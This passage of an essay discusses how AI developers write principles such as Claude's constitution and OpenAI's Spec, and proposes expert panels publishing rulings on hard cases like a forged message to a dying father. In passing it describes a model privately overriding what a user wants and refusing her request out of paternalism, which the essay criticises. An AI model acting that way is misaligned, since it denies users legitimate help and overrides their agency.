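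Principles are also quick to amend. A developer can rewrite a sentence and have an AI judge relabel every pair, whereas replacing human labels means paying people to label the pairs again. However, Mowshowitz observes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that a published constitution and the public discussion of it spread through the text that later models learn from. Future versions of Claude will therefore know what the earlier constitution said and that Anthropic changed it.

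The main weakness of written principles is that a model has to interpret them. In the case of the daughter who wants a forged message for her dying father, faithfulness to her intent favours writing it. Honesty, as the summary of the Spec defines it, concerns what the model itself knows and does, and may not cover a lie that she tells. Care requires considering the father, whom the message might comfort or wrong. The five values identify the right considerations but don't rank them for this case, so the decision depends on the model that applies them. Asking what a wise and ethical person would say has the same limitation, because the judge must already have some idea of what wisdom is.

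The new Spec addresses part of this problem. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency. The model may raise considerations the user might have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. This would rule out refusing the daughter merely because she might later regret the lie, but it doesn't settle what the model owes her father.

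Examples could narrow the gap if they dealt with cases as hard as hers. Mowshowitz's main complaint about the October update is that in many of its new examples, several reasons support the same answer, so they teach little about difficult cases.

OpenAI compares its Spec to a written constitution, which needs rulings on particular cases because its drafters can't foresee them all. Human judgement could supply similar rulings for AI judges to follow. A developer could ask a panel to decide a few thousand hard cases and publish its decisions and reasons, instead of collecting a million quick choices. In the case of the forged message, the panel could explain whether the problem is deceiving the father or using the brother's name. If five experts paid $100 an hour each spent half an hour on every case, 5,000 rulings would cost $1.25 million. Real deliberation would take longer and cost more,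 but even ten times that sum would be far less than the $250 million for a million pairs judged by five experts each.
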